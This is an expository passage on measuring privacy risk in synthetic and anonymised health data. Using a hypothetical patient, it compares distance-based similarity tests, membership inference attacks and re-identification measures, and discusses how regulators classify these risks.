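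1. The program draws an age at random from the ages of the real patients.
2. It builds a decision tree that predicts diagnosis from age. The tree sorts the real patients into age groups whose members have similar diagnoses. The program finds the group that fits the artificial patient's age and draws a diagnosis from that group.
3. It builds a second tree that predicts readmission from age and diagnosis, and draws a value in the same way.

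Repeating the draws fills the table. Other generators learn all the columns together. A Bayesian network models which columns depend on which, and a generative adversarial network trains one neural network to generate rows and another to distinguish them from real ones. Diffusion models, which are more recent, learn to turn random noise into plausible rows in many small steps.

None of these methods turns Ruth's row into a particular synthetic row. An attacker who matches a synthetic row to a voter list may find a name, but the row is not that person's record. Ganev and De Cristofaro (2026) report in *Rethinking Anonymity Claims in Synthetic Data Generation* that the European Commission's research centre concluded from this that synthesis makes an attack "virtually impossible". Snoke (2026) recounts in *How Should We Measure Empirical Risk when Synthesizing Population Data?* that statisticians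 proposed synthetic data in 1993 but rarely tested its risks for some twenty years, largely because they assumed that fake records could not harm anyone. That changed when large neural networks, which can memorise records, came into use.

The assumption can fail even with the simple trees. If a tree puts only three patients in a group and Ruth is one of them, about a third of the synthetic patients in that group get her diagnosis. If the groups are just as narrow in the next ten columns, the generator may rebuild most of her row. The row won't be marked as a copy, but someone who knows Ruth might recognise it.

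In partially synthetic data, every row still belongs to a real patient. If the hospital invents only the diagnoses, an attacker who finds Ruth's row sees a false diagnosis. If it invents only the identifying columns, as *Confidentiality and linked data* (2019) describes, her diagnosis and drugs are real and could still identify her. *Confidentiality and linked data* judged the risks from the synthetic files released by then to be relatively small, but that may not hold for a patient with a rare disease.

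### Identity disclosure when no row is real

El Emam and his co-authors reject the claim that fully synthetic data carries no risk of identity disclosure. They give the example of a small population with one European and one North African, both of whom are in the real data. The synthetic data also has one row for each, so an attacker can match both rows to people. The attacker learns roughly what the North African earns, because the synthetic income is $100,000 and the real one is $95,000. The European's synthetic income is $110,000 and the real one is $70,000, so that match doesn't reveal what the European earns.

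El Emam and colleagues count only matches of the harmful sort. With k and K as in the twelve-row table, where k is the number of real rows in a class and K the number of people in the population who belong to it, their measure is

risk = the larger of (1/N) Σ λₛIₛRₛ/kₛ and (1/n) Σ λₛIₛRₛ/Kₛ

Both sums run over the n real patients behind the synthetic table, and N is the size of the population. The first sum describes an attacker who picks a person and looks for them in the data, and the second an attacker who picks a record and looks for the person. The hospital cannot know which to expect, so it takes the larger result. Three further terms reduce the count:

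- Iₛ is 1 if at least one synthetic row has the same quasi-identifiers as patient s, and 0 if none does.
- λₛ allows for errors in the data and for matches that nobody can confirm. In earlier attacks, investigators could confirm only 23 per cent of suspected matches, and about 4.3 per cent of values in health data are wrong. With nine quasi-identifiers, that gives 0.23 × 0.957⁹, or about 0.16. To be cautious, the researchers then take the midpoint between this figure and 1, which is 0.58.
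- Rₛ is 1 if the attacker would learn something new. For a column such as diagnosis, the synthetic value has to be correct, and the rule works out to requiring that fewer than half of the real patients share it. For numbers, the synthetic value has to be reasonably close. This must hold for at least 5 per cent of the sensitive columns.

Suppose a synthetic row describes a woman in her thirties from the northern district. Ruth is one of 20 such women, so she adds 0.58/20, or 0.029, to the second sum, but only if the row also reveals something true about her. The researchers repeat the calculation for every subset of the quasi-identifiers and for coarser versions of them, and report the highest result.

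They tested the measure on a sample of 64,490 hospital discharges from Washington State and on 20,045 Canadian COVID-19 cases. The risk fell from 0.098 in the real hospital data to 0.0197 in the synthetic version, and from 0.034 to 0.0086 for the COVID-19 cases. Both synthetic tables are well below the 0.09 threshold, although the real COVID-19 data was already below it. An actual attack on the Washington data gives the measure some support, as 8 of 81 attempted matches were correct, a rate of 0.099.

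The result is good evidence that synthesis removes most of the ordinary linkage risk, but it is weaker evidence about patients like Ruth. The measure is an average, so 0.0197 could mean a small risk for everyone or a large one for a few. Neither attacker knows in advance who is in the data, whereas Ruth's colleague does. The measure also doesn't count false information, although an employer who believes a wrong diagnosis can do as much damage as one who knows the right one. The researchers tested only the tree method, and their affiliations include Replica Analytics, a synthetic-data company.

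### Measuring how close the rows are

Most organisations do something simpler and check whether the synthetic rows lie suspiciously close to real ones. Suppose the generator learned from three patients, described only by age and days in hospital: Ruth, aged 34, who stayed 21 days; a man of 70 who stayed 5 days; and a man of 72 who stayed 6 days. The distance between two records is the difference in years plus the difference in days.

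| Synthetic row | Nearest real patient | Distance | Distance to second nearest | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 36 years, 20 days | Ruth | 3 | 49 | 0.06 |
| 71 years, 5 days | Man of 70 | 1 | 2 | 0.5 |
| 72 years, 6 days | Man of 72 | 0 | 3 | 0 |

Three measures are in common use. Identical match share is the proportion of synthetic rows that exactly copy a real one, here one in three. Distance to closest record (DCR), shown in the third column of the table, is the distance from a synthetic row to the nearest real one. Nearest-neighbour distance ratio divides the distance to the nearest patient by the distance to the second nearest, and can reveal closeness to an isolated person that DCR misses. The row near Ruth is further from her than the second row is from the man of 70, but its ratio is much lower because no other patient is close to it.

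To turn the measures into a test, the hospital keeps some real patients out of the generator's training data. It then compares how close the synthetic rows are to the training patients with how close the held-back patients are. A typical rule for DCR uses the 5th percentile, the distance below which the closest 5 per cent of rows fall. The synthetic table passes if its 5th percentile is at least as large as that of the held-back patients. This is sensible because two real patients can resemble each other by chance, and the test should allow a synthetic row to resemble a real patient in the same way.

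The distance test can miss copied records because it looks only at the 5th percentile. In a synthetic table of 1,000 rows, that is about the fiftieth-smallest distance, so 40 rows could be near-copies of the 40 most unusual patients without affecting the result. The ratio test has the same weakness if it also uses the 5th percentile, and identical match share misses a copy with one digit changed. Ganev and De Cristofaro construct a small example from ten training records. They take the three outliers, alter them slightly, and add 70 copies of a single harmless point. The three near-copies make up 4.1 per cent of the table, just under the cut-off, and all three tests pass. In another example, the "synthetic" table is an exact copy of the ten held-back records. It also passes, because the tests check only for copying from the training data.

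Distance to closest record (DCR) can also raise false alarms. *Systematic Assessment of Tabular Data Synthesis* (2024) points out that where many patients are alike, a synthetic row will be close to one of them whether or not that patient was in the training data. So a poor score may mean only that the hospital has many similar patients.

Ganev and De Cristofaro also warn that the similarity scores can leak information. Several companies sell tools that compute these scores from the real data and show them to the customer for each generated table. An attacker who can test tables with and without a candidate record can find out whether the record is real by checking whether the share of identical matches changes. Half of the leading vendors nonetheless rely entirely on similarity measures, and the European Commission used them to assess synthetic records of cancer patients.

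### Membership attacks on a synthetic table

Ganev and De Cristofaro made their examples extreme on purpose. *The DCR Delusion* (Yao, Krčo and colleagues, 2025) compares the tests with membership attacks to see whether ordinary generators produce tables that pass and still leak. Ganev is also an author of this paper, so the two critiques are not independent. In the main attack, the shadow models are generators, half of them trained with Ruth's record, and each produces a synthetic table. In every table, the attacker counts the rows that match Ruth on randomly chosen sets of columns, such as age band and diagnosis, or sex, district and length of stay. The attacker then trains a program to tell from these counts whether a generator was trained with her record, and applies it to the hospital's table.

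The attack works if Ruth's presence in the original data slightly raises the number of synthetic rows that share some of her features, even if none of them is a copy of her row.

Yao and colleagues tested three older generators on three public datasets, two from censuses and one from a bank. For each of the nine combinations they attacked the 100 records that a vulnerability score rated most exposed, using 1,000 shadow models per record. In seven combinations every synthetic table passed all three similarity tests, and in the other two at least 88 per cent did. But in most combinations the attack reached an AUC of at least 0.6 for a sizeable share of the records, and for some it exceeded 0.8. The attack worked equally well on tables that passed the tests and tables that failed.

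Because the targets were outliers, the researchers also attacked every record in one combination of model and dataset, a Bayesian network fitted to census data. The AUC was at least 0.6 for 20 per cent of the records. That is a modest risk for any one person, but it shows that the risk extends beyond a few outliers.

A different attack, used on diffusion models, found more than 10 per cent of members without flagging any non-member. Each test had only 200 non-members, too few to rule out a false-positive rate of 1 per cent. A larger average DCR, which should mean a safer table, did not go with less successful attacks. The correlation between average DCR and attack success ranged from −0.03 to 0.47 when it should have been clearly negative, though each figure rests on only ten tables.

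Plasencia Palacios and colleagues assessed DCR much more favourably, by deliberately introducing risk and checking whether the measures detected it. In one experiment, they started with real records that had not been used to train the generator and mixed in a growing share of records that had. The DCR score, scaled from 0 (no detected risk) to 1 (the maximum), rose in step with the share. In another, they overtrained a neural-network generator until its loss on new data was twice the best value, and the score rose from nearly 0 to between 0.48 and 0.57 on the three datasets. The score also correlated strongly with the results of several attacks and was quicker to compute than most of them.

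Both findings can be true. Plasencia Palacios and colleagues tested whether DCR detects wholesale copying and heavy overtraining, and Yao's group accept that it catches severe cases. Plasencia Palacios and colleagues also used only attacks that work from the finished table, with no shadow models. Several of these attacks rely on distance, so some agreement with DCR is unsurprising. They left out stronger attacks as unrealistic, and they say that statistical measures typically don't account for uniqueness. Some of them work for Aindo, a synthetic-data company. A hospital could reasonably use DCR to catch a broken generator, but it would learn almost nothing about Ruth's risk from a pass.

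### Is the attack finding Ruth or just an outlier?

The best-known attack on synthetic data came earlier and remains disputed. Stadler, Oprisanu and Troncoso (2022), in *Synthetic Data*, concluded that synthetic data is "far from the holy grail" of private data release. They found that it gave no better trade-off between privacy and usefulness than traditional anonymisation and that its protection was hard to predict. Sarmin, Sarkar and colleagues (2024), in a paper with the same main title, reviewed the study's code and objected to the design.

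In the hospital experiment, Stadler's group fitted generators to samples of about 1,000 discharge records from Texas and attacked five patients, all with extremely high hospital charges. According to Sarmin and colleagues, the samples without a target included no patient with such high charges. An attacker could therefore tell samples with and without a target apart by average charge alone. When Sarmin and colleagues put a different high-charge patient into the test samples that lacked the target, the attack often mistook that patient for the target, and false positives rose sharply.

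The objection is fair because real hospitals treat more than one patient with a huge bill. But Sarmin and colleagues did not retrain the attacker. It had learned to treat any huge bill as a sign of membership, and a better attacker would learn to use the other columns to tell two such patients apart. The experiment therefore shows that the original success rates were too high, but not what they should be. For someone who really is the only such patient in the region, Stadler's design may give a nearly accurate estimate of the risk.

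Sarmin and colleagues also found the comparison with traditional anonymisation unfair, because Stadler's group had capped the highest values at the 95th percentile before making the table 10-anonymous but had given the generators the raw values. When Sarmin's group capped the values for both, synthetic data had the better trade-off. That is encouraging, but part of the protection now comes from capping, a traditional technique, which removes the extreme values of the most expensive patients that some researchers need.

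A third objection is weaker. Generators that were supposed to be differentially private gave two of the five targets less protection than differential privacy guarantees. Sarmin and colleagues blame the mismatch between samples with and without an outlier, but the guarantee is meant to hold for any two datasets that differ by one person, however unusual that person is. Stadler's group suspected a software fault, which seems a better explanation, especially as fixing each column's permitted range in advance brought the results closer to the guarantee.

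### A cheaper test, with puzzling results

An attack with a thousand shadow models per patient is slow. Pathak, Basak and Jana (2026), in *Quantifying Membership Disclosure Risk for Tabular Synthetic Data Using Kernel Density Estimators*, offer a faster check that a hospital can run before release. It fits the generator to half of its records and measures how far every record, in both halves, is from the nearest synthetic row. It then fits one smooth curve, a kernel density estimate, to the distances of the members and another to those of the non-members. For a record at distance d,

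probability of membership = M(d) / (M(d) + U(d))

where M and U are the heights of the member and non-member curves. The idea resembles the likelihood-ratio attack on predictive models, but everyone shares the same two curves, so the test cannot allow for Ruth being harder to imitate than most patients. Once the distances are known, which takes 30 to 90 minutes, it finishes within about 15 minutes on an ordinary processor. A shadow-model attack took between 5 and 21 hours to test ten records.

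Half the records in each test came from the generator's training data, so random guessing would be right 50 per cent of the time. The table shows accuracy for four of the six generators. CTGAN and DPGAN are both generative adversarial networks, but DPGAN is trained with differential privacy. TVAE compresses records and generates new ones from the compressed form.

| Data | CTGAN | TVAE | Bayesian network | DPGAN |
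|---|---|---|---|---|
| Boston hospital records | 76% | 89% | 68% | 59% |
| UK census | 50% | 50% | 63% | 58% |
| Texas hospital records | 84% | 78% | 98% | 71% |
| COVID-19 survey | 51% | 54% | 58% | 50% |

Some of these figures are hard to believe as measures of membership. A Bayesian network fitted to more than 460,000 Texas records mostly stores how often combinations of a few values occur, and it is hard to see how that could reveal the presence of nearly every patient. On the census data, the generator with formal protection appears to leak more than two without it. Pathak and colleagues say they divided each dataset "into two equal parts". If the halves differed in some other way, for example because a file was sorted by region, the curves would also reflect that difference.

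They also report that on the census tables the attack identified at least a tenth of members at a false-positive rate of one in a million. The test had only about 85,000 non-members, too few to measure such a rate. For TVAE, the distances of members and non-members were statistically indistinguishable, which is very unlikely if a tenth of the members stood out. The method is still useful if the hospital splits its records at random, but it also requires knowing who the members are. An attacker who doesn't know this must guess membership from the distances, and on the Boston records such an attacker did at best about as well as someone who calls everybody a member.

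### What the expert panel recommended

Many researchers don't measure privacy at all, although many measures exist. Plasencia Palacios and colleagues cite a review of 92 papers on synthetic data, in which 78 gave privacy as a purpose and only 39 measured it. In *A consensus privacy metrics framework for synthetic data*, Pilgram, Dankar and colleagues (2025) tried to settle which measures to use. They asked a panel of specialists to score proposed rules from 1 to 5 over three rounds, and the panel agreed on ten rules.

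The panel advised against using similarity measures alone to report privacy, because nobody can say what a given score means for a person. It recommended that organisations instead measure membership and attribute disclosure in several synthetic tables from the same generator, because results vary between tables. It considered a differentially private generator's privacy setting an inadequate substitute for measurement unless that setting is close to zero, the strictest value.

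Another rule is to base the test on the quasi-identifiers an attacker is likely to know. Assuming that the attacker knows every column, as many measures do, may not be the cautious choice, because in the organisers' simulation the estimated membership risk fell on average as they included more columns. In *Should we synthesize more than we need*, Pilgram, El Kababji and colleagues (2025) tested whether wider tables are riskier to synthesise. They made 6,354 versions of 12 medical datasets, with different numbers of extra columns, and fitted seven kinds of generator to 10,000 records at a time. Membership risk did not rise with the number of columns. If that holds up, synthetic data has an advantage over k-anonymity, where every extra quasi-identifier splits the classes further.

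The panel wants results compared with guessing. Many studies report the F1 score, which combines precision and recall into a number between 0 and 1. If half the people tested are members, an attacker who calls everyone a member scores 0.67. If one in ten is a member, the same attacker scores 0.18. An F1 of 0.6 could therefore be worse than guessing or a serious leak, depending on the share of members. The organisers proposed 0.2 above the guessing level, on a relative scale, as a reference point for membership risk, but the panel remained uncertain in its final scores, so there is no agreed limit.

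The panel's recommendation to test every record, rather than only those of people thought to be vulnerable, is the one most at odds with the research above. Pilgram and colleagues reason that a patient with rare quasi-identifiers may have ordinary sensitive values, and that a preselected group may leave out the people most at risk. Both points are right, but Yao's group chose 100 records per combination because their attack has to start over for each target, and testing everyone that way would take too long. A hospital that follows the panel will in practice use a faster and often weaker attack. It would probably do better to run a fast test on everyone and a strong one on a sample that includes patients like Ruth.

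### Learning a diagnosis without finding a row

Even if *RAPID* is right that fully synthetic tables usually carry little risk of identity disclosure, the colleague may still be able to learn Ruth's diagnosis from such a table. They could find the synthetic row most like Ruth and read its diagnosis, or train a predictive model on the whole table and enter what they know about her.

A correct answer is not a disclosure if it rests only on what is true of patients in general. Evaluators therefore run the attack on patients the generator learned from and on patients it never saw, and calculate

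excess = (success on members − success on others) / (100% − success on others)

If the attacker is right about 70 per cent of members and 60 per cent of others, the excess is 10 of a possible 40 percentage points, or 25 per cent. Plasencia Palacios and colleagues describe a stricter check, in which the evaluator replaces a patient's diagnosis with a random one before fitting the generator. General medical patterns cannot predict a random diagnosis, so an attacker who recovers it must be using something the generator memorised. When they applied this check to one common measure of attribute disclosure, they found that nearly all the apparent success came from general patterns.

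The panel accepted the comparison with non-members and added that the risk is unacceptable only if the attacker's success rate and its excess over the rate for non-members are both too high. If only the excess counted, a hospital might reject a table because the attacker's success rate rose from 1 to 3 per cent.

### When everyone is in the data

All these comparisons need people who were not in the data. Snoke points out that a national census or a complete regional register leaves out few people or none, so the usual tests lose much of their meaning.

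Membership in a dataset matters to a person only if it is sensitive and not already known, which rules out a census. A colleague may still want to know whether a woman in a register belongs to a sensitive group within it, such as women who have had an abortion. Snoke would not call that membership inference, because the woman is in the register either way.

The argument is convincing about harm but less so about measurement. A hospital can fit the generator with and without Ruth's record and see whether an attacker can tell the resulting tables apart. If so, her record has left a trace that an attacker may be able to use to learn something that is not public. One attribute inference attack does this by running a membership test for each diagnosis Ruth might have and choosing the one that fits best. But testing the records of a whole country this way would take a lot of computation, and tests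 that hold back half the records are impossible if the generator has to learn from everyone.

Singling out is easier when the source data is a complete register, because a row that is unique in the register is also unique in the population it covers. A synthetic version that reproduces the register faithfully also shows which combinations of attributes are rare. Snoke notes that neither membership nor attribute tests measure this risk.

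Attribute disclosure also loses its baseline, because there are no outsiders on whom to try the attack. No statistical test can decide which inferences are acceptable, and Snoke concludes that someone has to. Snoke suggests, only as ideas, basing the decision on the size of the group an inference concerns or the harm it could do.

The obvious solution is to fit the generator to a random sample of the register, so that some people are again left out and it is again uncertain who was included. Snoke cautions that a table made from a sample may not serve researchers who need the whole population. For example, if ten people in a register share Ruth's rare disease, a one-in-ten sample will miss all of them about 35 per cent of the time, and none of the synthetic patients will then have it.

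## How the two risks differ and how they combine

An organisation often releases more than one thing from the same records. The hospital might publish a table of its patients without names and, a year later, let outside researchers query a readmission model trained on the same patients. Its staff would probably assess the table for re-identification and the model for membership inference in separate reports. But an attacker can use both releases, and what they learn from one may help them attack the other.

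| | Re-identification from a table | Membership inference against a model |
|---|---|---|
| What the attacker already holds | A few facts about Ruth, such as birth date, sex and postcode | Ruth's full record, or at least every input the model needs, and usually the true outcome |
| What the attacker asks | Which row is hers? | Was her record in the training data? |
| What a success reveals | Everything else in her row | That she was in the data, and whatever follows from being in it |
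| Baseline | A row picked at random, which is right once in 1,000 tries if the table has 1,000 rows and she is in it | The share of the people tested who were in the training data |
| Usual measure | 1/k or 1/K, or the share of names that a test attack got right | The true-positive rate at a very low false-positive rate, or the AUC |
| What a failed attack shows | This attacker could not find her with these sources, but a new source could change that | This attack could not detect her, but she may still be a member and a stronger attack may find her |

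The biggest difference is that re-identifying Ruth's row gives the attacker her record, whereas a membership attack requires the attacker to have it already. The attacker therefore learns little new about her health from a successful membership attack, unless being in the data is itself revealing.

### Opposite assumptions about what is secret

The strictest measure of re-identification risk, 1/k, assumes a prosecutor, an attacker who knows that Ruth is in the table and wants to find her row to learn its contents.

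Membership inference reverses this. *Interpreting Differential Privacy in Terms of Disclosure Risk* (2025) analyses an attacker who has the complete records of everybody else in the data and also knows the target's attributes. The only unknown is whether the target is in the data. Kulynych and colleagues, who study singling out, attribute inference and reconstruction, need a different attacker, one who also knows everybody else's record but has only a rough idea, expressed as probabilities, of what the target's record contains.

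Both assumptions are cautious, but each is cautious about only one question. When the hospital calculates 1/k, it assumes the attacker already knows that Ruth is in the dataset, so the result cannot show whether anything leaks her membership. When it runs a membership attack, it assumes the attacker already has her record, so the result cannot show how easily a stranger who knows three facts about her could find her row.

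### The hospital's table and its model together

Suppose the hospital's table holds 1,000 of a town's 50,000 people. Ruth's equivalence class has 5 rows in the table, and 250 people in the town share its age band, sex and district. The chance of picking her row is

chance of a correct link = chance that she is in the table × 1/k

Her colleague knows that she was a patient, so the chance is 1 × 1/5, or 20 per cent. A stranger does not know. Of the 250 people in the town who fit the class, 5 are in the table, so the stranger's chance that Ruth is one of them is 2 per cent, and the chance of a correct link is

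5/250 × 1/5 = 1/250 = 0.4 per cent

This is the journalist risk, 1/K. The two standard measures therefore apply to the same table and differ only in how likely the target is to be in it. Anything that reveals the target's membership raises an attacker's chance of re-identifying them from 1/K towards 1/k.

Now the stranger gets access to the readmission model, which the hospital trained on the same 1,000 patients. The stranger also has the model's inputs for Ruth, and knows whether she was readmitted, from some other source such as an insurer's file. Suppose the best available membership attack has a true-positive rate of 5 per cent and a false-positive rate of 0.1 per cent, and that it flags Ruth. The base rate was 2 per cent, so the chance that she really is a member is

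(0.02 × 0.05) / (0.02 × 0.05 + 0.98 × 0.001) = 51 per cent

The chance of a correct link is now 51 per cent × 1/5, or about 10 per cent. The model contains no names or rows, but it has made a correct link to Ruth about 25 times as likely.

It does this for few patients. If the stranger had the inputs for the whole town, the attack would flag 50 of the 1,000 patients and 49 of the other 49,000 people. If every class were like Ruth's, picking a row for each of the 99 people flagged would give about ten correct links, compared with an expected number of less than one for 99 people chosen at random. The other 950 patients would be about as safe as before, because the chance that an unflagged person is a member falls only from 2 to 1.9 per cent. For the same reason, a failed membership attack shows little about any one person.

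The calculation requires that the stranger has the model's inputs from another source and that the table doesn't list them in the same detail. If the table listed Ruth's exact blood results, the stranger could search for them, probably find a single row, and not need the model. The combination matters when the hospital trained the model on details that it removed or blurred in the table. This is probably common, because hospitals blur tables to protect patients and train models on the raw data to make them accurate.

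The stranger also needs nearly all the inputs. An attacker who lacks some could try every possible value, and Domingo-Ferrer points out that someone with unlimited resources could in principle rebuild a whole training set by testing every possible record. But the number of tests soon becomes too large to run, and false positives make the attack unreliable well before that. If three inputs are missing and each has ten possible values, there are 1,000 versions of Ruth's record. At a false-positive rate of 0.1 per cent, the attack would flag about one wrong version, while the right one would have only a 5 per cent chance of being flagged.

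A true-positive rate of 5 per cent is in the normal range. In the attacks that Jebreel and colleagues reviewed, the true-positive rate at 0.1 per cent false positives ranged from 0.18 per cent, on a set of photographs, to 33 per cent, on the Texas hospital records. If Ruth were flagged, her chance of being linked correctly would be 0.7 per cent at the lowest of these rates and 17 per cent at the highest. The false-positive rate matters as much. Jebreel and Sánchez found that attackers who have to set their own cut-off often get more false positives than they aimed for. If the real false-positive rate were 0.3 per cent instead of 0.1, the chance of a correct link would fall from 10 to 5 per cent.

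Jebreel and colleagues would not call the attack in this example reliable. They require that, when one in ten of the people tested is a member, at least 95 per cent of those the attack flags are members. Here the figure would be 85 per cent. Only 16 of the 61 combinations of attack and dataset they reviewed met their standard. That standard makes sense for someone who wants to prove that Ruth was a patient, but a stranger trying to find her row needs only a better guess than before. Jebreel and colleagues accept that uncertain results may provide leads for further investigation.

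Even a perfect membership attack cannot raise the chance of finding Ruth's row above 20 per cent, because five rows still fit her. A hospital that chose its class sizes to limit prosecutor risk has therefore already allowed for such an attack, but one that relied on 1/K has not. El Emam and Dankar's case for using 1/K to keep more detail holds only while outsiders cannot tell who is in the table. Before releasing a model trained on the same patients, the hospital should check whether outsiders could use it to find out.

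The 20 per cent limit applies to finding Ruth's row, but the stranger may be able to learn her diagnosis without finding it. If all five patients in Ruth's class have heart failure, anyone who is 51 per cent sure that she is in the table is at least 51 per cent sure of her diagnosis.

A case in the EDPB's draft guidelines depends on the same point. A research institute holds a table of patients' diagnoses with their sex, year of birth and shortened postcode. Someone who knows these three facts about a patient, and knows that the patient is in the data, can link the table to other information about that patient. The institute lists the people who might obtain the table, including its own staff, hackers and anyone who receives it by mistake, and concludes that none of them would know who is in it. Friends and relatives might know, but the institute thinks it extremely unlikely that a leaked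 copy would reach them. It also notes that nobody can work out from the table itself who was included. This reasoning is sound for the table alone, but if the institute later published a model trained on the same patients, it would have to reassess whether anyone could find out who was in the data.

An attacker can also combine the attacks in the opposite order. Re-identifying Ruth's row in a detailed table gives the attacker her record, which is what a membership attack requires. They could then use it to test whether models from other organisations, such as an addiction clinic, were trained on her data. The hospital's version of her record might work even if the clinic had trained on an earlier one, since memorisation can carry over to a patient's later records. No study in this literature seems to have tried the whole chain, so its success rate is unknown.

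### What identity disclosure implies about membership

Anyone who finds Ruth's row in the table also learns that she is in it. But an attacker can be certain that she is in the table and still not know which of five rows is hers.

*Methods for Generating and Evaluating Synthetic Longitudinal Patient Data* (Perkonoja, Auranen and Virta, 2025) reviews 36 publications on synthetic records that follow patients over time. Only 19 evaluated privacy. Of these, 11 tested for membership disclosure, 9 for attribute disclosure and 6 for identity disclosure. Perkonoja and colleagues suggest that researchers may skip the identity test because they assume identity disclosure is unlikely if nobody can infer membership.

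This assumption is logical if finding a row proves membership, because data that gives no clue to membership then cannot let anyone find a row. But it requires that no attack could infer membership, and a test shows only that one attack did not. Perkonoja and colleagues similarly object that researchers do not always measure membership disclosure correctly. The assumption also fails if membership was never secret. For example, a register may cover everyone in a region, and its rows may still be unique.

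Similarly, Yeom and colleagues proved that inferring attributes is at least as hard as inferring membership, by turning an attack on attributes into one on membership. Suppose an attack infers patients' diagnoses from a model, and works better on patients in the training data than on others. To test whether Ruth was in the training data, the attacker hides her diagnosis, lets the attack guess it, and calls her a member if the guess is right. This membership attack has exactly the same advantage as the attack on diagnoses.

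Membership is the easiest of the three things to learn, so testing for it is a good way to get early warning of any leak. It is also often the least harmful, so a hospital that wants to know how much harm a release could do needs to measure the other two as well.

### When membership alone does harm

According to *How to Get Actual Privacy and Utility from Privacy Models*, re-identification and membership inference violate privacy only if they lead to attribute disclosure. Whether membership inference does so depends on what the attacker already knew about the target.

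Suppose 200 people in the town have HIV and a study has enrolled 100 of them. The organisers release a model, and an attack on it has the same rates as before, 5 and 0.1 per cent.

If the attacker starts from a list of the 200 people with HIV and wants to know who joined the study, the base rate is 50 per cent, and a flagged person has a 98 per cent probability of being a member. But the attacker learns nothing about anyone's health, since everybody on the list was already known to have HIV.

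If the attacker is an employer who has no such list and tests the whole town, the base rate is 0.2 per cent, and the attack would flag 5 members and about 50 other people. The probability that a flagged person has HIV is about 9 per cent, up from 0.4 per cent. The employer is much less certain than the person with the list but can do far more damage, because some employers would act on a 9 per cent chance.

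Pilgram and colleagues use a similar pair of scenarios to criticise how researchers test synthetic data. Researchers usually justify a membership test by describing an attacker like the employer, but the test compares members with non-members from the same population, as the person with the list would. The test's score does not apply to the employer's case, because the base rate is different and an attack tuned on people with HIV may produce more or fewer false positives among people without it. The expert panel therefore recommended measuring membership disclosure only where the attacker would learn something new about targets drawn from the same population as the training data.

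*Towards Better Attribute Inference Vulnerability Measures* (2025) argues that membership tests do not measure privacy loss in any meaningful way, because they detect only whether someone was randomly selected from a group of known people. If everyone in the group has lung cancer, knowing who was selected reveals nothing new. This argument is right about the tests and about an attacker who has the list of group members, but it does not cover an employer who doesn't know who belongs to the group.

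Jebreel and colleagues call their version of the argument the membership paradox. If the training data covers a whole population, everybody already knows who is in it. If it covers only part of the population, anyone can deny being in it, because the record the attacker detected might belong to somebody similar. In Domingo-Ferrer's example, Alice finds that the training data included a record matching what she knows about her neighbour Neil, but Neil can say that the record belongs to another man with the same characteristics. His denial is more believable when the data covers a smaller share of the population.

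The first half of the paradox depends on which population one means. A registry of every HIV patient in a region covers everyone there with HIV, but an employer who doesn't know whether Ruth has HIV doesn't know whether she is in it. Domingo-Ferrer himself makes an exception for data in which everyone shares a disease. Neil's denial is plausible if Alice knows only his age, job and postcode. But a membership attacker usually has the full record, and hardly anyone else will have the same birth date and ten blood results. If the model uses only a few coarse inputs, the attack can detect only that somebody with those values was in the data, so Neil's denial is still plausible.

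The sceptics could make a better argument based on what the attacker already knows. Someone who has an HIV patient's full record will normally see the diagnosis or the drugs in it, so they don't need a model to learn the diagnosis. Membership in the training data reveals a disease only if the attacker has the person's inputs to the model and those inputs don't reveal the disease themselves. One example would be a model that predicts depression among people with HIV from their age, sleep and questionnaire answers, because an employer could have the same information from a workplace wellbeing survey. This harm is therefore real, but most predictive models will not meet the conditions for it.

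Membership in some other datasets reveals less sensitive information. In the EDPB's example, a dataset made from the members of a rowing club lets someone infer that Alex rows there. Ganev and De Cristofaro mention a much more sensitive case, a synthetic dataset on victims of human trafficking and their exploiters, released by the UN's International Organization for Migration. Revealing that a victim was in the original data could put them in danger, and the organisation used differential privacy when it made the synthetic version.

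An attacker learns nothing from a membership attack if they already know that the person's record was in the training data. Ruth's colleague knows that she was in hospital. If the hospital says that it trained the model on every patient, the colleague can infer that her record was used, and even a perfectly accurate membership attack would leave the chance of finding Ruth's row at 20 per cent.

### Where membership inference belongs

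In 2014, EU authorities named three risks in anonymised data: singling out, linkability and inference. The list predates membership inference attacks on predictive models, and researchers and regulators disagree about which of the three risks covers them.

Ganev and De Cristofaro treat membership inference as a test of linkability because a successful attack links a person's record to the model's training data. They follow Stadler, Oprisanu and Troncoso, who described linkability as a game. One player decides at random whether to include the target's record in the original data, then hands over either that data or a synthetic version of it. The other player has to say whether the original data included the target's record. If the second player does as well with the synthetic version as with the original, synthesis has given the target no protection. Ganev and De Cristofaro call the test a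 proxy and acknowledge that it misses some real linkage, such as matching synthetic rows directly to an outside database.

The EDPB's 2026 draft lists membership inference under inference instead. Its linkage test is whether someone could match a record to another record about the same person in a separate dataset, according to PPC Land's *EDPB replaces 2014 anonymity test with 3 part framework for ad data*. A predictive model normally has no records to match. The draft also says membership inference may be a first step towards other inferences, which is how the stranger used it against Ruth.

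Some statisticians regard membership disclosure as the identification risk of synthetic data. Snoke explains that linking a synthetic row to a person is not considered meaningful when every row is artificial. Identification risk then normally means the harm from learning that someone contributed to the original data, and researchers commonly measure it with a membership attack. *Generation and evaluation of synthetic patient data* uses "identity or membership disclosure" as the name of a single risk, whereas the expert panel on synthetic data used separate definitions of the two.

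*A Unified Framework for Quantifying Privacy Risk in Synthetic Data* (2022) tests linkability directly and rejects membership inference as a stand-in for it. The attacker has two partial records, for example one with a patient's age and district and another with a diagnosis and drugs, and uses the synthetic table to decide whether they describe the same person. The attacker links the records if both are closest to the same synthetic row.

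The categories are loose. Plasencia Palacios and colleagues observe that every attack uses some outside information about the target, so one could count every attack as exploiting linkability. They also note that Stadler's group modelled all three of the dangers the authorities named as kinds of membership attack.

The choice of category has practical consequences:

- It can decide whether anyone runs the test. ICO's *How do we ensure anonymisation is effective?* names two key indicators of identifiability, singling out and linkability. An organisation that checks only these, and files membership under inference, may never run a membership attack.
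- It can give a release credit for a test that nobody ran. If a low membership score counts as evidence against linkability, the hospital could pass its synthetic table without ever trying to match the rows to a voter list.
- It can change the verdict on the same result. Under the EDPB's draft, an inference counts against a release only if it concerns a particular person, could affect their rights and interests, and does not follow from general knowledge. Learning that Ruth was in a random half of a known group of patients might not qualify. If membership inference is a test of linkability, any successful attack counts, however harmless.

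The EDPB's classification describes membership inference best, since the attacker infers a fact about someone whose identity and record they already have. The statisticians' usage is the most likely to mislead, because a reader who sees a figure for "identification risk" will think of names. But the hospital still has to include membership in its linkage assessment, since Ruth's chance of being linked to her row depends on it.

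### Misreading one score as the other

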